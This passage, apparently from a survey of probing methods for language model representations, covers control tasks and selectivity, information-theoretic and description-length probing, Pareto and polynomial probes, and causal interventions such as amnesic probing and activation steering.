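They also compared the errors of the two kinds of probe on parts of speech. The MLP was better at telling adjectives from nouns in phrases like "rental equipment", but it often labelled singular names ending in "-s", such as "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co.", as plural. They suspect that the MLP separately picked up signs that a word was plural and signs that it was a name, then combined them into a distinction that ELMo had not made.

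Control tasks measure memorisation, but a powerful probe can do more than memorise. Random tags contain no regularities beyond the word itself, so a control task cannot show whether an MLP has worked out tree depth from parts of speech. For some datasets, such as the Tense task of Conneau and colleagues, a control task would show nothing. If each target verb were given a random tense, a probe of any size would score about 50 per cent, because the test verbs are never targets in training.

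### The two layers of ELMo

Selectivity can reverse a conclusion about the encoder. Several studies had found that probes predict parts of speech better from ELMo's first contextual layer than from its second. Hewitt and Liang found the same with their linear probe, but the second layer had the higher selectivity:

| Vectors | Real tags (per cent) | Random tags (per cent) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
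| Untrained LSTM on ELMo's word vectors | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| ELMo, layer 2 | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |

Their explanation is that layer 1 is closer to the input, so a probe can more easily identify each word. Most words have a usual part of speech, so a probe that can identify the word can often predict its part of speech. A probe on layer 1 could therefore be more accurate even if layer 1 doesn't represent parts of speech any better.

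The untrained LSTM is another example. It comes within 0.3 points of layer 2 on the real tags, but the random tags are much easier to predict from its vectors. Probes on layer 2 therefore probably rely less on word identity, so the small gap on the real tags doesn't show that layer 2 learned nothing about parts of speech.

In Hewitt and Liang's results for dependency edges, the bilinear probe has a higher selectivity on layer 1 (6.7) than on layer 2 (6.2). This is an exception to their claim that selectivity is consistently higher on layer 2 across all their probes.

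Where the reversal does occur, layer 2 leads by 5.4 points in selectivity because it scores 6.0 points lower on the random tags and only 0.6 points lower on the real ones. A layer can therefore become more selective just by making words harder to recognise, so the reversal doesn't show that layer 2 is better at parts of speech either.

### Do random labels isolate the probe?

Hewitt and Liang write that only the probe can learn a control task, since no encoder has seen the random tags. Li, Cotterell and Sachan tested this in *Probing via Prompting* (2022) by giving the same control task to probes on GPT-2 and on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights. If success depended on the probe alone, the probes should do equally well on both models.

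"Probing via Prompting" compares two ordinary probes with a method that needs no separate classifier. The method puts a trained prefix, a sequence of adjustable vectors, in front of the input, and GPT-2 then predicts the label as the next token.

| Accuracy in per cent | Real tags, trained GPT-2 | Random tags, trained GPT-2 | Real tags, random weights | Random tags, random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
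| Prefix | 94.3 | 74.5 | 13.1 | 7.7 |
| MLP probe | 94.0 | 69.6 | 47.9 | 45.7 |
| Logistic regression | 89.6 | 48.8 | 38.8 | 35.8 |

The MLP's accuracy on random tags dropped from 69.6 to 45.7 per cent when the model had random weights, so the control task measures the representation as well as the probe. The two checks also give conflicting results for the prefix. It is the least selective of the three methods in the random-tag check, with a difference of only 19.8 points, but it learns the least on its own in the randomised-model check, where always choosing the most common tag would already score 12.6 per cent.

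This makes selectivity less reliable for comparing layers or models, since their vectors differ in how easily a probe can recognise words. It matters much less when comparing the linear probe and the MLP on the same ELMo layer, because both receive identical vectors. The two ordinary probes of Li and colleagues are harder to compare, because logistic regression received GPT-2's last layer while the MLP received a learned mixture of all layers.

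### The argument for the most accurate probe

The approaches so far treat a probe's ability to learn as a contaminant. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, reject this. They treat probing as the estimation of mutual information, for which a probe gives only a lower bound. For a representation R, a property T and a probe q, the bound is

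I(T; R) ≥ H(T) − H_q(T | R)

Here H(T) is the uncertainty about the property before seeing the vector. H_q(T | R) is the probe's cross-entropy, the average number of bits needed to encode the correct label using the probe's predicted probabilities.

For English parts of speech, the entropy of the tags, H(T), is 3.61 bits, and the best probe on multilingual BERT left 0.23 bits of uncertainty. Apart from sampling error, the vectors must hold at least 3.38 bits of information about the tags. A weaker probe that left 0.50 bits would show only that the same vectors hold at least 3.11. Every improvement in the probe brings the estimate closer to the true value, so a researcher should use the best probe available, however complex. On this view, a probe that learns the task is no different from one that finds the information in the vectors.

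Pimentel and colleagues then show that the approach defeats itself. By the data-processing inequality, no computation can add information, so BERT's vectors cannot reveal more about a sentence's grammar than the sentence does. If BERT also gives every word in every sentence a different vector, the vectors determine the sentence, and nothing gets lost. The two amounts are then equal:

I(T; BERT(S)) = I(T; S)

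"Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure" assumes that an encoder gives different sentences different vectors. The paper treats this assumption as mild because there are only countably many sentences and uncountably many possible vectors, so two sentences would practically never share a vector. But the assumption is just as mild for an encoder with random weights. A perfect probe would therefore find the same information in a trained and an untrained encoder, and its score would describe the language instead of the model.

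The theorem doesn't cover every representation in this field. For example, an average of word vectors loses the word order, so no probe can recover it.

Experiments by Pimentel and colleagues also show how far real probes are from perfect ones. For each estimate in eleven languages, they trained 50 MLPs of varying size and kept the best. They compared BERT with fastText, which gives each word the same vector in every context. In theory, BERT can't hold less information than fastText. But for parts of speech, the BERT estimate was higher in only five languages. In Turkish, 0.36 bits of uncertainty remained with BERT and 0.23 with fastText. With limited training data, the probes evidently failed to extract all the information. For dependency labels, BERT did better in all eleven languages, with the largest gain, about 12 per cent, in English.

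The paper also criticises control tasks. It argues that there is no reason to penalise a probe for memorising well, since learning a language involves a great deal of memorisation. In real text "love" can be a noun or a verb, but a control task gives it just one random tag, which removes the ambiguity that makes tagging interesting. The best solution to a control task is a look-up table with no trained parameters. On the names ending in "-s", the paper replies that the more accurate probe misleads researchers less because it makes fewer mistakes overall.

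In *Information-Theoretic Probing*, Pimentel and colleagues ask researchers to define ease of extraction more rigorously, rather than recommending ever larger probes as a way to understand encoders. That seems right, because most people who probe an encoder want to know what it has done to the sentence, and they can't learn this from a measure that gives the same value for the encoder's output and the raw text.

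The two camps may also disagree less than they seem to. Pimentel and colleagues propose control functions, which keep the labels and degrade the representation, for example by replacing each contextual vector with a fixed vector for the word. *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) concludes that changing the labels and changing the representation are equivalent as long as the control is random. It recommends choosing probes with such a control instead of by cross-entropy alone.

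### Measuring effort in bits

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) measures ease of extraction as a number of bits. In its setup, Alice has a set of vectors and their labels, Bob has only the vectors, and Alice wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. If the vectors predict the labels well, she can save bits by using a probe, but Bob must be able to obtain the same probe.

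With the online code, Alice and Bob agree in advance on the probe's design, starting weights and training procedure. Alice sends the first block of labels uncompressed. Both then train the probe on that block, so Alice never has to send the probe itself. She uses its predictions to compress the next block, in which a label the probe gives probability p takes −log₂ p bits to send. They retrain on everything sent so far and repeat until Bob has all the labels.

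Take 16 sentences labelled for tense and two imaginary encoders. For simplicity, suppose the probe gives every correct label in a block the same probability:

| Labels in the block | Labels used for training | Encoder A: probability | Encoder A: bits | Encoder B: probability | Encoder B: bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0.50 | 2.00 | 0.50 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.50 | 2.00 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.90 | 0.61 | 0.60 | 2.95 |
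| 8 | 8 | 0.95 | 0.59 | 0.90 | 1.22 |
| **Total** | | | **3.84** | | **8.16** |

Without a probe, the labels would take 16 bits to encode. Encoder A shortens the message by a factor of about 4.2, and encoder B by a factor of 2.0. After training on all 16 sentences, both probes might reach the same accuracy on new ones, and an ordinary probing score would then show no difference between the encoders. The code is shorter for encoder A because its probe needed fewer examples.

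Voita and Titov also use a variational code, in which Alice does transmit the probe. The code's length is the number of bits needed to describe the probe's weights plus the number needed to describe the labels given those weights. Weights that need less precision take fewer bits, and the training method removes units the probe doesn't need. Training therefore determines the probe's size, so the researcher doesn't have to choose it.

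They applied both codes to the tagging data of Hewitt and Liang, with an MLP that had two hidden layers of 1,000 units:

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Online code, real tags (kilobits) | Online code, random tags (kilobits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed word vectors) | 93.7 | 96.3 | 173 | 302 |
| 1 | 97.5 | 91.9 | 96 | 515 |
| 2 | 97.3 | 89.4 | 115 | 717 |

On layer 0, the probe was more accurate for random tags than for real ones, but the random tags took almost twice as many bits to encode. The variational code gave a similar result. On layer 1, training cut the probe's two hidden layers to 55 and 35 units for the real tags, but only to 272 and 260 for the random ones.

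Description length also separates trained from untrained encoders more clearly than accuracy does. When Voita and Titov replaced all of ELMo's weights above the word vectors with random ones, accuracy on dependency labels in layer 1 fell from 94.0 to 90.3 per cent. The description length, measured with an online code, grew from 74 to 106 kilobits, an increase of more than 40 per cent.

The results were also more stable than accuracy. Layer 1 had higher accuracy than layer 2 with one random seed (97.48 against 97.31 per cent) and lower accuracy with another (97.38 against 97.48), but the code for layer 1 was clearly shorter with every seed.

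So description length again ranks layer 1 above layer 2, contrary to selectivity. The two measures disagree because selectivity subtracts the control task. Subtracting the code length for the real tags from that for the random ones would also favour layer 2, with a difference of 602 kilobits against 419 for layer 1. Which layer is better therefore depends on whether easy access to word identity should count against a representation, and no measurement can settle that. Easily recognisable words help someone who wants to build a tagger, but they are a confound for someone who asks whether the network has formed a category like "noun".

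A short code doesn't prove that the encoder represents a linguistic category, either. Joining word vectors to copies of themselves helped Kunz and Kuhlmann's probes without adding information, and it would presumably shorten an online code too.

### Accuracy against complexity

In *Pareto Probing*, Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues (2020) argue against choosing probes by a single number. Choosing only for accuracy runs into the problem that every good encoder contains everything in the sentence. Choosing only for simplicity favors one-hot vectors, which have one entry per vocabulary word, all zero except for a 1 at the word in question, and so contain only the word's identity. In their tests, sufficiently simple probes almost always predicted parts of speech and dependency labels better from one-hot vectors than from BERT. This is because a very simple probe can use little more than a word's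 identity, and no representation makes that easier to read than a one-hot vector does.

They therefore train many probes on each representation and plot accuracy against complexity. A probe is Pareto optimal if no other probe is both simpler and more accurate. Suppose three probes have complexities of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, and accuracies of 0.70, 0.65 and 0.85. The probe with complexity 0.3 drops out, because a simpler one is more accurate. The other two form the Pareto frontier, and the area under it, called the hypervolume, summarises the representation:

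(0.5 − 0.1) × 0.70 + (1 − 0.5) × 0.85 = 0.705

A representation has a large area if simple probes do well on it and complex probes do even better. The paper advises against reporting the area without the curve.

The result depends on how one measures complexity. For linear probes, Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues use the rank of the weight matrix, which is how many independent directions in the vector the probe can use, and the nuclear norm, which reflects the overall size of the weights. To compare probes of different kinds, they shuffle the labels of the training data and record how many the probe can still fit. Unlike a control task, this test gives different occurrences of the same word unrelated labels and measures accuracy on the training data.

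On the two tasks, fastText's fixed vectors often had a higher hypervolume than BERT's contextual ones. Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues attribute this to the "toyish" tasks, in which the word alone reveals so much of the answer, rather than to fastText encoding more grammar. They propose full dependency parsing instead, where the probe has to find the links between words as well as label them. BERT's vectors did far better than the fixed ones on that task.

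This directly challenges keeping the questions simple, most strongly for tasks on single words. Knowing which words occur helps less on TreeDepth, where the Naive Bayes baseline of Conneau and colleagues scores 24.1 per cent, against 51.7 per cent for the MLP on the translation encoder. But full parsing brings back some of the ambiguity of downstream tasks, since a parser can fail for many reasons.

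### Probes that do not depend on the coordinates

Even with all these measures, the researcher must still choose a family of probes. Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, try to derive this choice from a principle. If two language models produce the same outputs for every input, the same kind of probe should be able to detect the same properties in both.

Lee and Kondor's argument starts at the last layer, where a model multiplies its final vector h by a matrix to get a score for each word in its vocabulary. Rotating or stretching all the final vectors leaves the scores unchanged if the matrix is changed to compensate. They prove that if two models with final vectors of the same size always give identical scores, their final vectors differ only by an invertible affine map, h′ = Ah + b, where the matrix A rotates or stretches the vectors and b shifts them. The proof requires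 that the final vectors span the whole space and that the output matrix has full rank, so that no direction is unused.

A family of probes should therefore be affine-invariant, meaning that whenever it contains a probe f(h), it also contains f(Ah + b) for every invertible matrix A and every vector b. Otherwise, a property could look accessible in one model and inaccessible in a twin whose representations differ only by such a transformation.

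They also require the family to be shallow, meaning that it is a finite-dimensional linear space, so every probe is a weighted sum of a fixed, finite set of functions. They prove that, apart from the family containing only zero, the only families of continuous functions that meet both requirements are those consisting of all polynomials up to some degree. Degree 1 gives the linear probes, and degree 2 adds the squares of the entries and the products of pairs.

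A vector with a single entry h shows why polynomials are special. Shifting h² by b gives (h − b)² = h² − 2bh + b², which is still a weighted sum of h², h and 1. Shifting the absolute value |h| by b gives |h − b|, which has its kink at b instead of 0. Each new shift of |h| is not a weighted sum of the earlier ones, so no finite set of functions is enough to express them all.

The theorem excludes MLPs because they fail its second requirement, that the probes form a linear space. The sum of two MLPs with 50 hidden units each may need 100. MLPs with 50 hidden units do meet the first requirement, since their first layer can absorb any affine change of coordinates. Anyone who limits a probe's capacity in another way, such as by its number of units, has no reason to give up MLPs. Lee and Kondor themselves work mainly with a restricted set of polynomials that isn't a linear space either. A full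 degree-2 polynomial on a 768-entry vector has 296,065 coefficients, compared with 769 for a linear probe, so they prefer to multiply just two weighted sums of the entries and add a linear part.

The principle also affects how to measure a probe's complexity. If we multiply every entry of a representation by ten, a linear probe can make the same predictions with weights a tenth of the size. The probe's rank stays the same, but its nuclear norm falls by a factor of ten even though the information in the representation hasn't changed.

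Lee and Kondor first hid two values, each 1 or −1, in 64-entry vectors to show that a probe's degree matters. The probes had to tell whether the two values were equal, as in the earlier example. Linear probes were right 50.1 per cent of the time, and quadratic probes were always right.

They then studied subject-verb agreement in three Pythia models, with 70, 160 and 410 million parameters. They applied 30 linear probes to a subject's vector and 30 to a verb's, and trained another probe on the 60 scores to tell whether the two words agree in number. They report AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen agreeing pair scores higher than a randomly chosen non-agreeing one, where 0.5 is chance.

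| Probe on the 60 scores | Pythia 70M | Pythia 160M | Pythia 410M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.733 | 0.740 | 0.755 |
| Full quadratic | 0.819 | 0.855 | 0.872 |
| Product of two weighted sums | 0.901 | 0.930 | 0.955 |

The full quadratic probe fitted its training data almost perfectly but did worse on new pairs than the single-product probe, so a more flexible family of probes is not always better in practice. The product has an advantage here because two words agree when both are singular or both are plural.

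The experiment also illustrates the danger that Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema had in mind. To keep probes from recognising particular sentences, Lee and Kondor took the subject and the verb of each pair from different sentences. The model never processed the two words together, so it cannot have computed whether they agree. Its vectors contained the grammatical number of each word, and the probe compared them. A high score for the degree-2 probe is therefore good evidence that the vectors contain grammatical number, but no evidence that Pythia computes agreement.

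The theoretical argument also applies only to the final layer. Lee and Kondor acknowledge that middle layers may have other symmetries, which could allow richer families of probes.

### Which probe for which question?

| Probe or measure | Question it can answer |
|---|---|
| Linear probe | Can a weighted sum of the vector's entries predict the property? |
| Degree-2 polynomial | Can products of pairs of entries predict it where a weighted sum can't? |
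| Most accurate probe available | What is the least amount of information about the property that the vector must contain? |
| Control task | How well could this probe do on these vectors by recognising words and memorising a label for each? |
| Online code | How quickly does the probe learn to predict the property as it gets more examples? |
| Pareto curve | How much accuracy does each increase in the probe's complexity buy? |

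A comparison of a trained encoder with its untrained version should include a probe of limited capacity. If training on translation raised the linear probe's TreeDepth score by clearly more than the 5.5 points the MLP gained, the likely explanation would be that training had mainly made the information about depth easier to read.

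## Does the model use the property that the probe finds?

Even if a property is easy to read from a vector, the model may not use it. Suppose an encoder stores tense in the first entry of its sentence vector, and the next layer multiplies that entry by zero. A linear probe on the sentence vector could score 100 per cent on tense, but tense would have no effect on the model's output.

Simplifying a probing task can't show whether the model uses a property, because a probing experiment doesn't involve the model's output. The probe receives the representation at layer l, which Belinkov writes as f_l(x), so nothing after layer l can change its score. Two models with identical layers up to l will get the same score on every probing task at that layer, even if only one of them uses tense in its later layers.

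Real networks also contain information that doesn't determine their answers. *Can LSTM Learn to Capture Agreement?* (2018) describes a network that predicts the suffixes of Basque words. Even when the network predicted the wrong suffix, it still contained much of the information needed for the right one.

### A property that cannot help

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested whether encoders record a property that is useless for their task. They trained sentence encoders on natural language inference with MultiNLI, which has 392,702 training pairs. For one control dataset, they kept only the 69,652 pairs in which the main verbs of both sentences are in the past tense. Because tense doesn't vary in these pairs, it can't help to decide whether one sentence follows from the other or contradicts it. They built two more control datasets in the same way,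 one with only singular subjects (102,452 pairs) and one with only singular direct objects (43,178 pairs).

For comparison, they trained the same encoders on equally large samples of MultiNLI in which the property varied. They then used an MLP with 200 hidden units to probe all the encoders on Conneau and colleagues' Tense, SubjNum and ObjNum tasks, where guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time.

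| Probe accuracy in per cent | Tense: varied | Tense: constant | SubjNum: varied | SubjNum: constant | ObjNum: varied | ObjNum: constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summed word vectors | 82.4 | 82.2 | 76.6 | 75.7 | 75.5 | 74.4 |
| LSTM, average of states | 82.9 | 82.8 | 79.5 | 78.8 | 76.1 | 75.5 |
| LSTM, largest values | 81.1 | 81.0 | 78.6 | 79.5 | 74.8 | 72.4 |
| LSTM, last state | 80.4 | 78.4 | 81.5 | 78.9 | 72.7 | 72.8 |

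Holding the property constant lowered the probe's accuracy by 0.8 points on average and by 2.6 at most, and accuracy rose slightly in two of the twelve comparisons. A researcher who saw only the probe's 82.8 per cent accuracy on tense might well conclude that the encoder needs tense for inference, although distinguishing past from present main verbs was no help with its training data.

The control is imperfect. Ravichander and colleagues selected the pairs with a parser and some simple rules, which reproduce the original probing labels in only 88 to 89 per cent of cases, so the selected pairs probably include some sentences with the other value. The control also covers only one word per sentence. The number of the other nouns still varies, and it can matter for inference, since "two dogs" does not follow from "a dog". It can also help a SubjNum probe predict the number of the subject. The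 encoders may therefore have needed grammatical number for the task, even if they did not need the number of the subject.

Much of the information came from the word vectors. The encoders started from GloVe vectors, which were already trained on large amounts of text. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random word vectors instead, accuracy on tense fell from 82.5 to 61.4 per cent for the LSTM that averages its states. Across all encoders and tasks, scores with random starting vectors were between 60 and 70 per cent. Again, holding the property constant changed the scores by at most two points.

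### The letter c

To study a property with no possible use, Ravichander and colleagues replaced English with strings of the letters a and b. A string "entails" another if both begin with the same letter, so an encoder needs only the first letter of each. The researchers inserted a c at a random later position in some of the strings, and the probe had to tell whether a string contained a c. They used four rules for inserting it:

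| Where the c appears in the training data | Could it help with the task? | Probe accuracy (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| In a random half of the strings | No | 90.3 |
| In first strings that begin with a | No, it only repeats what the first letter shows | 93.6 |
| In all strings that begin with a | Partly, it can stand in for the letter a | 91.1 |
| In both strings whenever the answer is "entailed" | Yes, it gives the answer away | 100.0 |

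The LSTM solved the entailment task perfectly in all four cases. Guessing on the probing task would score about 50 per cent, so the encoder must have encoded the c even when the letter was pure noise. An untrained LSTM might have encoded it too, so the experiment doesn't show that training caused this. Either way, it would be a mistake to take the probe's score as a sign that the model uses the information.

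Smaller encoders solved the task equally well but retained less information about the c. Larger probes did not consistently score higher. Ravichander and colleagues also tried to make the encoder drop this information by training it against a classifier that looked for the c. When the c was inserted at random, that classifier ended up with near-chance accuracy, but a new classifier trained on the finished vectors still found the letter in over 94 per cent of cases.

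They conclude that probing should not be used to identify what a model relies on. They still consider it useful when someone plans to reuse the vectors for a different task, because then the vectors' contents matter, not how the information got there.

### Nudging the vector

A more direct test is to change the representation and see whether the output changes. *Under the Hood* (Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues, 2018) used this test to study subject-verb agreement in an LSTM language model. In "An official estimate issued in 2003 suggests", the model should give "suggests" a higher probability than "suggest", because "estimate" is singular.

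They first trained probes to predict the number of the verb from the model's internal states. On the second layer's hidden state, the probe was right 90 per cent of the time in sentences where the model chose the correct verb form, and 62 per cent where it chose the wrong one. The difference appeared as early as the subject, so they intervened there:

1. Stop the LSTM after it has processed the subject.
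2. Let the probe predict singular or plural, and compute its error E against the correct answer.
3. Calculate how E changes with each entry of the state h, which is the gradient ∂E/∂h.
4. Move the state a little in the direction that reduces the error: h′ = h − 0.5 × ∂E/∂h.
5. Let the LSTM continue with h′ and compare the probabilities of the two verb forms.

In the example, "suggests" and "suggest" had scores of −5.75 and −5.70 before the change, so the wrong form scored slightly higher. Afterwards the scores were −5.69 and −6.44. The scores of the words in between hardly changed. The paper calls these values perplexities, but they are presumably log probabilities, since they are negative.

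On the test set, accuracy rose from 78.1 to 85.4 per cent for natural sentences and from 70.7 to 75.6 per cent for nonsense versions, in which random words of the same grammatical type replace the original ones. There are only 41 natural sentences, so the first gain amounts to three sentences. Even if no sentence went from right to wrong, that gain would not be significant under McNemar's test (χ² = 3, below the threshold of 3.84). The gain of 18 sentences among the 369 nonsense versions is firmer evidence, though these are not fully independent because each natural sentence has nine nonsense versions.

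Giulianelli and colleagues take the result as evidence that the LSTM uses the features their probes pick up. They report no comparison with random changes of the same size, but a random change would be unlikely to favour the correct verb so often, so the later steps of the LSTM seem to respond to the direction that the probe found. It is harder to say how much the model normally relies on that direction, because the researchers supplied the correct answer and strengthened the signal themselves.

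### Removing a property by projection

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) removed the property from the model's representations. If a model needs parts of speech to predict words, its predictions should get worse without them.

To see how the removal works, take vectors with two entries. One past-tense sentence has the vector (2, 1) and one present-tense sentence has (−1, 0). A linear probe has learned the direction w = (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1. Its weighted sum, w · h for a vector h, is 2.0 for the past sentence and −0.6 for the present one, so the sign shows the tense. Projection subtracts from each vector h the part that lies along w:

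h′ = h − (w · h)w

- Past: (2, 1) − 2.0 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, −0.6)
- Present: (−1, 0) + 0.6 × (0.6, 0.8) = (−0.64, 0.48)

Both new vectors score zero on the old probe, so it can no longer distinguish them. A new probe still can, because the first entry is still positive for the past and negative for the present. Removing this second direction as well turns both vectors into (0, 0), which erases tense along with all the other information in them.

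Elazar and colleagues used a method called iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which repeats these steps in a much larger space. It trains a linear probe, removes the directions the probe uses, and trains another probe on what remains, until a new probe does hardly better than always choosing the most common answer. They applied it to the final vectors of BERT, which have 768 entries, and then used BERT's output layer to predict the words. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions. Before any removal, the model predicted about 94 per cent of words correctly, mostly because its input included the word it had to predict.

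| Property | Probe accuracy (per cent) | Directions removed | Word prediction after removal | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Fine part of speech | 89.5 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Coarse part of speech | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Named entity | 93.5 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

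Elazar and colleagues report no correlation between how accurately a probe finds a property and how important that property is for word prediction. Probes found the start of a phrase more accurately than the grammatical relation, but removing phrase starts did not harm the model's predictions, while removing grammatical relations severely damaged them. The paper prints the correlation coefficient as 8.5, which is impossible, but its table gives −0.09 between probe accuracy and the loss in word prediction.

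With only six properties, even a fairly strong correlation could go undetected. The losses are also hard to compare because, as the researchers point out, removing a property with more classes means removing more directions. Phrase boundaries are better evidence, since a probe detects them well and the output layer evidently doesn't use them. But when BERT had to predict hidden words, removing phrase boundaries lowered its score by 0.8 and 1.5 points, slightly more than random removal did, so it may use them slightly in that task.

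The errors a model makes after information is removed can show what it used that information for. After coarse part-of-speech information was removed, BERT's accuracy in predicting hidden determiners such as "the" fell from 82 to 17 per cent, but its accuracy on hidden nouns fell only from 43 to 34 per cent. In some sentences, BERT predicted "rotate", "say" and "final" instead of "and", "of" and "a".

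Elazar and colleagues also removed information about parts of speech from individual layers of BERT. With the words visible, probes could read parts of speech from every layer with over 80 per cent accuracy, but removing the information did the most damage in layer 11 of 12, lowering word-prediction accuracy by about 41 points. When it was removed from one of the first seven layers, later layers largely recovered it.

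### Did the removal take too much?

For grammatical relations, the method removed 738 directions from vectors with 768 entries, and removing random directions did almost as much damage. Accuracy in predicting hidden words fell to 4.7 per cent in both cases. By Elazar and colleagues' standard, these results are no evidence that the model uses grammatical relations.

As a second check, the researchers gave the model the correct labels back and retrained its output layer. This should restore accuracy if only the labels were missing. Accuracy on visible words returned to at least 92.7 per cent for five properties, but only to 73.8 per cent for grammatical relations, so the projection must have removed other information too.

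Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the experiment for three of the properties. Removing random directions did more damage than INLP for grammatical relations and fine-grained parts of speech. They then tried two methods that remove far fewer directions. Mean projection removes one direction per class, the difference between the class's average vector and the average of the others. LEACE provably removes all linearly readable information about the property.

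| Word prediction in per cent (94.1 before removal) | Grammatical relation | Fine part of speech | Coarse part of speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | 8.7 | 14.6 | 73.0 |
| Random, same number as INLP | 4.7 | 4.9 | 90.2 |
| Mean projection | 79.5 | 65.4 | 86.9 |
| LEACE | 86.8 | 71.0 | 90.2 |
| Random, same number as mean projection | 94.0 | 93.9 | 94.1 |

After removal with either method, a new linear probe did at most a few points better than always choosing the most common class. The loss from removing grammatical relations fell from 85 points to 15 or 7, depending on the method, so most of the original loss came from removing other information too. Both methods still hurt word prediction clearly more than random removal did, which supports the main idea. But fine parts of speech now seem to matter more than grammatical relations, the reverse of the original result.

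### Did the removal take too little?

Many researchers remove only the direction that their probe found. Jiang (2026) argues in *Refit the Probe* that this cannot show whether a model needs a property. In Jiang's example, a property y appears twice in a vector, h = (y, y), and the probe uses the first entry. Removing that entry leaves (0, y), and a new probe can read y from the second entry without loss. The model's output collapses if its later layers use the first entry and does not change if they use the second. The property is still available in both cases, so neither result shows whether the model could do without it.

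Jiang tested this on small networks trained on formal tasks, such as tracking whether a string of bits has contained an odd number of ones so far. After Jiang removed one direction, a new probe came within 0.02 of the original accuracy in 58 of 60 runs. On two of the three tasks, removing one direction reduced the networks' accuracy by at most 4.9 per cent. Repeatedly removing directions, up to 100 of the 128, eliminated between 78 and 98 per cent of the accuracy above chance in nine of ten cases, while removing random directions eliminated less than 4 per cent. The test that removed only one direction had therefore made the networks seem to use the property less than they did.

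The argument is about whether the model needs y, which is a stricter condition than whether it uses y. If the later layers in the example read the first entry, the model does use y, and a large drop correctly shows this, as long as the entry carries nothing else important. The drop doesn't show that the model would fail without y, because it might have learned to read the other copy instead. Finding no drop is much less informative. Jiang recommends training a new probe after every removal, which takes little work.

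In two larger pretrained models, repeated removal brought the new probe down to chance in only 4 of 16 runs before reaching the limit of 256 directions. All these methods also remove only what a linear probe can read, so a later layer may be able to use a non-linear trace of the property. In one run, the network still solved its task after the property was no longer linearly readable. Jiang did not test linguistic properties, but the example with two copies applies to any vector, and language has plenty of redundancy.

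Interventions that add or change a property face a different objection. Jiang cites a finding by Makelov and colleagues that such an intervention can make the model behave as if the property had changed, but through a pathway that is normally dormant.

### Interventions on large language models

Recent work applies similar tests to models with billions of parameters. In *Steering Language Models in Multi-Token Generation*, Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025) studied tense and aspect. Aspect distinguishes "she drives" from "she is driving" and "she has driven". Linear probes on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B were almost perfect, with F1 scores of 1.00 for tense and 0.98 for aspect. The researchers then computed a direction for each tense and aspect and added a multiple of that direction to the model's internal vector at every step as the model wrote a sentence.

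When the model could write any sentence, this produced the intended tense in an acceptable sentence in 94 per cent of cases for Llama and 96 per cent for Qwen. For aspect, the figures were 66 and 51 per cent. Probes read the two properties almost equally well, but the researchers could control tense much more reliably than aspect. When the model had to repeat a given sentence or change its tense or aspect, success ranged from 18 to 73 per cent.

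These are the best results from a search over layers and strengths, and the researchers' own probes judged whether the output had the right tense. The examples support the effect on tense, but they also show side effects, so the added direction evidently encoded more than tense. Steering one sentence about the sun shining brightly towards the present tense, which it already had, turned it into a sentence about a 25-year-old student.

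*Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues, 2026) measures such side effects for subject number in Llama-3-8B and Pythia-70M. It reports completeness, which is how fully an intervention switches the number, and selectivity, which here is how well the intervention preserves the number of another noun before the verb. An older method that shifts vectors along a probe's directions scored 0.95 for completeness on Llama and nearly 1 on Pythia, but only 0.65 and 0.32 for selectivity. Shifting vectors along a probe's directions can therefore change the intended property but also disturb unrelated ones.

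The researchers' own method needs no probe for the intervention. It moves the vector in the direction that raises the score of "are" and lowers that of "is". It reached about 0.94 for completeness and 0.81 to 0.85 for selectivity, but the researchers calculated both measures with separate probes rather than from the model's choice of verb. They also intervened in the final layer, where a step in this direction favours "are" by construction. This is useful for controlling a model, but it gives little evidence about whether earlier layers use a category like "plural".

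A property can also come in degrees, such as how strongly a verb favours "gave the boy a book" over "gave a book to the boy". Zhou, McCoy and Frank (2026), in *Causal Interventions on Continuous Variables*, edited this verb bias in vectors from large language models, and the models' preferences for sentence structures shifted accordingly. The same vectors encoded error signals that could have driven the models' learning from examples in the prompt, but the models did not use them when producing sentences. This is good evidence that current models still encode some information they do not use.

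### What a result supports

| Evidence | What it supports | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| An accurate probe, no intervention | The vector contains information that correlates with the property | Whether any later layer uses it |
| Removing the probe's directions hurts the output more than removing equally many random ones | The output depends on something in those directions | Whether that is the property or something correlated with it |
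| Removal has no effect, and a new probe still finds the property | Very little, since the information is still there | Whether the model uses a remaining copy |
| Removal has no effect, and a new probe fails | The model does not need the property in a form this kind of probe can read, at that layer | Whether it uses a non-linear trace, or information from elsewhere in the network |
| Changing the property changes the output as expected and little else | Later layers can respond to the property | Whether they do so in normal operation |

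The tense score of the French translation encoder belongs in the first row. To find out whether the translation system uses tense, a researcher could remove tense information from the vectors that the decoder receives and confirm with a new probe that it is gone. The researcher could then count how many French verbs change tense and compare that with the count after a random removal of the same size.

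## Do scores on simple tasks measure overall linguistic ability?

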